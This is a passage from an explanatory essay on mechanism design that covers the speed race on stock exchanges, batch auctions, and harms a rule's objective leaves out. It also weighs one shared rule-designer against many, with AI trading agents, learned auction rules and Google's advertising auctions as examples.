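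Exchanges' records were also incomplete. The usual trading data show only changes to the list of standing orders. An attempt to snipe or cancel a quote that arrives too late changes nothing, so it does not appear. Because researchers could see only the winner of each race, they could not tell that there had been a race. To an outsider, a sniped quote looked like any other sale at a price the seller had offered.

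In the meantime, people argued without good evidence. The writer Michael Lewis called the market "rigged", while the head of a lobbying group for high-speed traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Aquilina and colleagues could settle part of the dispute because Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain every message between firms and the exchange, including failed attempts. According to *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), the public data feed of CME, the large American futures exchange, still omits failed attempts.

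Regularly revising the proxy also helps less when records are missing. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human sees the whole state of the world at each review, including the attributes the proxy omits. A designer who sees only the score will find it higher at every review and conclude that she has nothing to revise.

### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose to end the race with *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. Orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous.

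In the example with ten firms, the quoting firm would usually have time to cancel before the auction closed. If it did not, the others would have to compete on price for the 100 shares, bidding it up to about £10.05 and leaving no profit in sniping. A lead of 10 microseconds would matter only when news arrived in roughly the last 10 microseconds of the interval, about once in every 10,000 pieces of news.

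The main objection to batch auctions is delay. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, points out that no trades can happen between auctions, so no new price can form. News that arrives just after one auction can't affect the price until the next. Long intervals make prices stale, but short ones bring back some of the race, so the designer must also choose the interval length. In Aldridge's model, batch auctions create less total welfare than continuous exchanges, partly because even the most urgent traders wait half an interval on average. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) adds that traders cannot be sure an auction will fill their orders.

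Taiwan provides the best evidence for this objection. Aldridge reports research finding that after the 2020 switch to continuous trading, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while the accuracy of large companies' prices changed little. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller shares lost more. The case is weaker evidence about Budish and colleagues' proposal than it first seems, because Taiwan's auctions had been running every five seconds rather than every tenth of a second. When Taiwan had earlier shortened the interval from 25 seconds to 5, market quality improved overall.

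Batch auctions have spread mainly in Europe, where several venues run them alongside continuous trading. They grew from 3.1% of trading in European companies' shares in 2022 to 6.2% in 2025, according to the *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Union's markets regulator. Over the same period, ordinary continuous trading on public order books fell from 54.4% to 44.6%. The trading firm Virtu put periodic auctions at 13% of volume in April 2026 in its *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026), but its total included fewer kinds of trading. In the United States, the exchange IEX instead delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds.

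Some investors choose batch auctions to avoid the speed race, though the European figures don't necessarily show that investors in general reject it. In its response to the *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets*, NBIM credits batch auctions with eliminating the race and reducing costs. NBIM manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund and holds about €170 billion of shares in EU companies.

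But other explanations fit too. European law limits *dark trading*, in which venues do not display orders in advance, and some of that trading moved to batch auctions when regulators first enforced the limits in 2018. NBIM thinks a newer cap has had the same effect, but that cap began to bind only in October 2025, so it cannot explain most of the growth since 2022. ESMA's stakeholder group, SMSG (2026), notes that batch auctions grew at a similar pace in Britain, which has dropped its cap. It also suggests that calm markets may have drawn trading away from continuous order books. Batch auctions may also attract traders because they often trade at prices between the standard steps that apply elsewhere. In the first half of 2025, each did so in at least 40% of its transactions.

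Europe's batch auctions also rely on prices from the continuous market they were meant to replace. Aldridge cites ESMA's 2019 finding that traders had tied 99.9% of their orders in these auctions to prices set elsewhere, and that about 80% of orders traded at the midpoint between the continuous market's buying and selling prices. These auctions can protect a trader from snipers, but if everyone moved to them, traders would have no outside price to tie their orders to.

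### Oversight or trade-off

The rule's origins suggest that exchanges overlooked the race, rather than foreseeing it and accepting it as a drawback of immediate trading. Aquilina and colleagues trace both continuous-time trading and the processing of orders one by one back to human trading. On a trading floor, giving priority to whoever came first caused no race worth billions, because nobody could react in a millionth of a second. When exchanges automated the rule, computers applied it far more literally than people had. In a letter to America's derivatives regulator, Budish and colleagues wrote that continuous markets "implicitly assume that computers and communications are infinitely fast", an assumption under which nobody could gain by being faster.

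The race is much harder to call an oversight today, because Budish and colleagues had described the problem and a solution by December 2013. Regulators in several countries have since investigated high-speed trading and ruled on particular proposals to slow orders down, but they have not agreed on a general response. Taiwan chose continuous trading in 2020, when the argument against it was well known. Defenders of high-speed trading also have a serious case, which Romero (2015) summarises in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* as more efficient and more liquid markets.

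The omission thus seems to have become a trade-off once people noticed it, but the exchanges that decide whether to keep the rule also profit from it by selling fast data feeds and space close to their computers. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites later work by Budish and others that gives this income as the reason established exchanges do not adopt batch auctions. An investor who wanted a different balance between speed and cost would have to persuade a designer who earns money from the present one, or find another venue. Competition between venues has given European investors such an alternative, which is evidence that self-interest can sometimes restore what a rule omits, though so far it has done so slowly and for a small part of the market.

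### When omissions stay small

Many rules have omissions that do little harm for decades. Giving priority to the earliest order was such a rule while people did the trading, because they could exploit it only weakly. An omission may therefore start to matter only when participants become more capable, so a rule's good record with slower or less determined participants is limited evidence of how it will perform later.

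Spare resources help too. If the city in the earlier example had started with output at 0 and air quality at 2, it would have been using only half of its capacity, and planners could have raised output to 2 without worsening the air. The two attributes would have conflicted only once the spare capacity ran out, so a designer who watches for that point gets some warning.

Quick revision limits the damage if somebody can see the omitted value and has both the power and the incentive to change the rule. In share trading, these were split between different parties for years. Exchanges had the records of failed orders and could change their own rules, but they had less incentive to do so because they also sold speed. Investors had the incentive but neither the records nor the power.

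An omitted value is also safer when it moves with a measured one, as equality did with total earnings under Koster and colleagues' planner for a shared pool. Suppose polluted air makes the city's workers ill, so that output can never exceed air quality by more than 2 points. Planners who care only about output will then stop at an output of 3 and air quality of 1, which leaves the city better off than at the start. But the planners now gain from anything that weakens the link between output and air quality. If factories can replace sick workers with machines, output will rise again and the air will get worse.

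## Whether one designer's errors are safer than many

Everyone who plays under a rule is exposed to its designer's omissions, which seems a good reason to have many designers instead of one. That comparison leaves out errors on the participants' side. The VCG mechanism relies on participants to know what each outcome is worth to them, and some people now let AI agents buy, sell and negotiate for them. Each agent works from its own rough account of what its owner wants, which can also be wrong.

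### Errors that enter through the reports

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the book-swapping experiment that Chen and colleagues cited, had employees in six offices each bring a book to give away and spend about five minutes telling Claude, the company's AI model, what they like to read. An agent running on Claude then traded for each employee. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the participant's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the participants.

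Incentive compatibility does not protect participants from agents that misjudge their preferences. Suppose participant 1 in the power-plant example sends an agent that values plant A at 8 for her, when it is worth 10. The agent's best strategy is to report 8. Plant B then wins by 14 to 13, and she gets 4 from it, although a correct report would have left her with 5 after her payment. The mechanism has worked as designed but has picked the plant that is worth less in total to the three participants.

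Agents can also play badly even when they know the right values. In *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), four language models were given values between $0 and $49 and bid in second-price auctions with three bidders. All four bid too low on average, by $0.50 to $5.30, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid too high. The researchers then ran the auction with a rising price, so that an agent only had to decide at each step whether to stay in. Gemma 3 27B, the worst of the four models, had bid $5.30 too low on average and now bid $0.30 too low. The researchers deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes, and more capable models already bid close to their true values.

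Central rules seem to suit AI agents in other ways. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation with rules such as deferred acceptance, in settings that included school admissions and nursery places. The rules generally produced more stable and more efficient matches, and the agents ranked their options honestly far more often than people do in comparable experiments. But their honesty did not always follow the theory. Agents can't gain by misreporting their preferences under top trading cycles, yet it did not always produce more honest rankings than an adjusted form of deferred acceptance that lacks this property.

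Better models and simpler rules can therefore reduce mistakes in strategy, but neither gives an agent information about what its owner wants. The effect of this in a large market depends on whether the agents' errors cancel. Suppose 100 agents each misjudge the value of a plant by 2, in random directions. The total is then typically off by about 20, or 0.2 per person. Suppose instead that all 100 agents run on the same model, which undervalues something people rarely mention in a short chat, such as quiet, by 1 per person. The total is then off by 100. The company that built the model has made an error that affects everyone at once, as a designer's would, although it did not write the market's rules.

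The people affected by an error may not notice it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In the run whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One participant ended up with the same snowboard he already owned, because the interviews were short and nobody could intervene during the trading.

In two parallel runs, Anthropic randomly assigned people either a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5, to trade for them. Over all the runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with one model and $38 with the other. Participants rated the two models' deals about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced), so a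 mechanism designer cannot count on people to complain when they get worse deals.

### A hundred markets

Even if agents represented people perfectly, the number of designers would matter. Suppose 100 markets each face a choice like the one between the two plants. Any designer has a 10% chance of missing the harm, and a market loses 3 if its designer misses it. One designer might write the rules for all 100 markets, or each market might have its own designer, with errors independent of the others'.

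| | One shared designer | 100 independent designers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 30 | 30 |
| Chance of no loss at all | 90% | About 1 in 38,000 |
| Chance of losing more than 60 | 10% | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of losing 300 | 10% | Practically zero |
| Standard deviation | 90 | 9 |

The expected loss is the same with one designer as with many, so someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either. With many designers, at least one market almost certainly suffers a loss, but it is practically impossible for all of them to. A single designer usually causes no loss, but occasionally causes one in every market.

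The independence of the 100 designers is the least realistic part of this calculation. Designers read the same textbooks and copy successful rules, as stock exchanges did with the continuous order book. If the correlation between any two designers' errors is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the total loss is

$$9\sqrt{1 + 99\rho}.$$

A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 9 to about 30, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 64. A hundred designers who start from the same template offer much less protection than a hundred who work independently.

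A loss of 300 could also be much more than ten times as bad as a loss of 30, which adding up the losses ignores. If ten cities have bad air, people can move away and the other ninety cities can help pay for the damage, but neither is possible if all 100 have bad air. If the harm to society equals the square of the total loss, the average harm is 9,000 under the shared designer and 981 under the independent ones.

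A single designer with the budget of 100 could, however, check her work much more thoroughly. If she cut her chance of missing the harm from 10% to 4%, the expected loss would fall from 30 to 12. But under the squared measure, she would have to cut that chance to about 1.1% to match the independent designers. The case for a single designer is therefore much stronger for harms that people can repair than for harms that could overwhelm them.

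### Reading and correcting one objective

The calculation also leaves out how long an error lasts. If the losses recur every year, a fault that people fix quickly does less harm than one that persists. A shared objective has an advantage here because everyone it harms takes the same complaint to the same office. Their combined numbers may get them a hearing, and one correction then repairs all 100 markets. When ten separate designers have missed the harm, ten groups of residents each have to discover it and persuade someone to fix it.

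Suppose people correct a shared error after two years, but scattered errors last five years on average. The expected loss is then 60 with one designer and 150 with many. These durations could easily be reversed, because when every market shares a rule, people have no market with a different rule to compare it with. An official algorithm may also discourage people from arguing about the goal at all, as Hitzig fears.

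An objective written as a line of code is easy to read, but the rule a network learns from it may be very hard to read. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to read the rule learned by an auction network similar to RegretNet. Their main case has two bidders and five items. They trained a second network to break the first one's internal activity down into 512 *features*, at most 32 of which are active at once for any bidder and item. When they ran the auction with activity reconstructed from these features, its outcomes barely changed, so the features had captured nearly everything that affected the result.

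The researchers then turned each feature up and down. For 165 of the 512, this moved an outcome such as revenue steadily in the direction they had predicted. They also had a language model describe when each feature becomes active, and tested whether the descriptions could predict this in new auctions. The feature was active in half of the test auctions. Predictions that a feature was active were right 63% of the time, and they identified 67% of the active cases. Guessing would score about 50% on both. The description of one feature, supposedly a sign that a bidder gains little, did worse than guessing.

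An auditor can therefore learn a good deal about how such a rule works, though she cannot yet rely on a description in words. The audit is less useful for finding omissions. Kong and colleagues link the features to seven measures, including revenue, total value, each bidder's gain and the most that bidders could gain by lying. All seven come from the bidders' values, the allocation and the payments, so they, like the VCG mechanism's records, would not show the harm downwind of plant A. An auditor could add an eighth measure for that harm, but only if she already suspected it and had data on it.

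Correcting a learned rule is also harder than changing one line. Turning up 26 of the 165 features significantly increased what bidders could gain by lying, while turning up 17 others significantly reduced it. A designer who adjusts a feature to favour some outcome may therefore make the auction less truthful. She might do better to change the objective and retrain the network, which is easier when there is only one. The researchers also audited two other auctions and found features specific to each, so 100 separately trained auctions could require 100 audits.

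### Designers with interests of their own

A readable objective helps only if the person who can change it wants to. Hurwicz discussed this problem in his Nobel lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?" Participants can break a mechanism's rules, so somebody has to enforce them. The enforcers have interests too, so somebody has to watch them. Hurwicz thought this chain could end if it reached people who enforce the rules because they believe in them, but a designer who relies on such people is relying on something other than incentives.

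A seller who runs an auction can sometimes cheat without being caught. Suppose three people bid 90, 60 and 30 in a sealed-bid second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If each bidder sees only her own bid, the seller can tell the winner that somebody else bid 89 and charge her 89 instead of 60, and she cannot find out. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction *credible* if the seller cannot gain from cheating that bidders cannot detect. A sealed-bid second-price auction is not credible, and a bidder who suspects the seller has a reason to bid less than her true value. An auction in which the winner pays her own bid is credible, since she knows what she bid, but it isn't truthful. Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximising auction can be truthful, credible and limited to a single round of sealed bids.

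An auction with a rising price can be both truthful and credible, because the seller doesn't know how high the last bidder will go. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the second-last bidder drops out at 60. The seller can sell at 60, or invent a rival and push the price to 70. The remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 100, so she has a three-in-four chance of staying in until 70. Inventing a rival would therefore bring in 52.5 on average, less than the 60 from selling honestly. The rising-price format also improved the bidding of Zhu and colleagues' AI agents the most, which gives a designer a second reason to consider it, although it takes longer than a sealed-bid auction.

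Two American courts have examined how Google ran its advertising auctions. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in online search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. He found that Google had raised advertisers' prices by adjusting the auctions. For example, it could boost the runner-up's score so that the winner had to pay more. It made such changes in steps small enough for advertisers to mistake them for ordinary price fluctuations.

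In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had also illegally monopolised markets for the technology that websites use to sell advertising space. Google ran both a leading auction exchange and the software through which websites chose among exchanges. For several years, running both let Google see the best competing offer before its own exchange bid.

In September 2025, as part of the remedy in the search case, Mehta ordered Google to disclose material changes to its text-advertising auctions. Google appealed in January 2026, and the US Justice Department did so in February. Disclosure makes it easier for advertisers to object to a change, but Google still chooses the settings.

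Google's auctions may have pursued its own revenue very accurately, and nothing suggests that Google misstated its objective. When a designer has a stake in the outcome, her objective can harm the people subject to her rules even if it states exactly what she wants, and better methods of specifying objectives would not help them. This is a serious argument against a single designer, because anyone who wants to profit from the rules has to capture only one person. With 100 designers, they would have to capture many to do the same damage.

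### Competition between designers

Google could raise its prices because advertisers had few good alternatives. Designers have to consider what participants want if participants can easily leave. In the earlier example of a seller with two bidders, a reserve price of 1/2 cut the bidders' combined gain from 1/3 to 1/6. If a nearby seller offers a similar item without a reserve, bidders have good reason to go there, and they can do so without persuading the first seller to change its objective.

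Competition between designers has the opposite effect on people outside the mechanism. Suppose two designers compete to run the choice between the power plants. The first penalises the harm downwind and selects plant B, while the second ignores that harm and selects plant A. The residents downwind would prefer the first designer but are not her customers, and the participants as a group do better, before payments, under the second.

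This also changes the calculation for the 100 markets. If ten designers have missed the harm, polluting firms in the other ninety markets may move to those ten. The designers who penalized the harm then lose business, and some may drop their penalties to win it back. The omission could spread from ten markets to most of them, even though the other designers knew about the harm.

Friedrich Hayek, in defending markets, questions whether anyone needs to choose an objective for the economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argues that the facts an economy depends on are scattered among millions of people and that no planner could collect them. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and everyone who uses tin economises, without knowing why. Nobody has to write down how much each use of tin is worth to society. An error by one buyer or seller usually affects few other people, and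 others can profit by correcting it.

Prices can do this only once people know who owns what. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek writes that much depends on the precise legal definition of property in different things. He gives factory smoke and noise as examples of harm that the price mechanism cannot handle, and says that people must find a substitute for prices in such cases. Plant A is one of them. A market has no single objective, but its property rules still determine whether the residents own clean air or have to buy it.

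A follower of Hayek could answer that no single person designed those rules either. Judges worked out much of the law on nuisance one dispute at a time, and they could abandon a principle that turned out badly. This is a good answer because it describes how a society can improve its rules without first agreeing on a complete objective. But the process works only if harmed people can bring their disputes to court and courts rule quickly enough. Customs that AI agents develop among themselves in a few days might be well established before a judge hears about them.

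Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, are a likelier outcome than one ruler or open competition. This could combine the drawbacks of the other two, because each platform would have enough users for its omissions to do widespread damage, and someone harmed by agents from two platforms would have nowhere to complain. Baronchelli proposes dividing powers among different institutions, as existing markets do, and asks whether an injured person can reach someone with the authority to put things right. For the residents downwind, being able to reach such a person may matter more than how many designers there are.

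### Markets built for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how to build such institutions before AI agents do most of the trading. They use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with each other. Someone may build one on purpose, or one may emerge as companies release trading agents. Its *permeability* is how much it and the ordinary economy can affect each other. The researchers expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people intervene.

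They worry most about a crisis that spreads. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have turned a fall in American share prices into a sudden collapse. Agents that make thousands of decisions in an instant will often be too fast for people to supervise, so designers would have to build in safeguards beforehand. Revising the objective at intervals would come too late for a crash that lasts minutes. They propose, among other things, a separate currency for AI agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money, to slow the spread of a crisis.

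A boundary like this could let people share one designer without risking all 100 markets together. Suppose the shared designer first tries her rule in ten markets, and the trial reveals a missed harm 80% of the time. The chance of losing 300 falls from 10% to 2%, and she has an 8% chance of losing 30 in the trial markets before she corrects the rule. The expected loss falls from 30 to 8.4, well below what 100 independent designers would lose without trials of their own.

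The 80% is the weak point. A trial reveals a missed harm only if the harm occurs during the trial and somebody measures it. A sealed sandbox would have no residents downwind, so the rule would pass the test however much smoke the plant would produce. Opening the boundary lets the designer see more of what her rule does to outsiders, but it also exposes them to her mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents in riskier sectors may need to prove themselves in a sealed environment first. That makes sense for crashes and other failures among the agents, but a small open trial with careful measurement would be more informative about an omitted harm to outsiders.

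Proposals for markets inside the sandbox also involve choices of objective. Marginal Revolution's *Summary of a new DeepMind paper* (2025) explains that agents could bid for resources such as data and computing power, and that equal starting budgets could stop some agents from having an unfair advantage. Equal budgets would remove one source of the gap between need and ability to pay. But they would treat a person who needs a lot of computing power the same as one who needs almost none, which is again a judgment about whose needs count.

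Equal budgets would not make the agents equally good at using them. Everyone in Project Deal started with $100, and the stronger model still got better prices. Tomašev and colleagues expect this advantage to grow as agents negotiate more often. They foresee "high-frequency negotiation", in which people want ever faster agents to avoid losing out to one another, as trading firms did on the stock exchanges. A designer could limit the number or speed of negotiations, but she would have to choose the limit, just as she would have to choose the length of a batch auction.

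The researchers also propose "mission economies", in which many agents work towards one large goal, such as solving a scientific problem. This arrangement is the most exposed to a shared omission, because every agent would be rewarded according to the same statement of the goal. It could also be the easiest to debate in public, because people would know the goal and who had chosen it.

Nobody can set the permeability of the whole agent economy alone. Tomašev and colleagues describe it as a collective property that results from many people's choices and that they can change only by coordinating. A company that connects its agents to outside markets wins business, while everyone shares the added risk of a crash. Each of 100 independent designers could therefore have good reasons to open her market to the others. Their mistakes would then spread between markets, and none of them would have the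 authority to correct the rest, as a single designer would.
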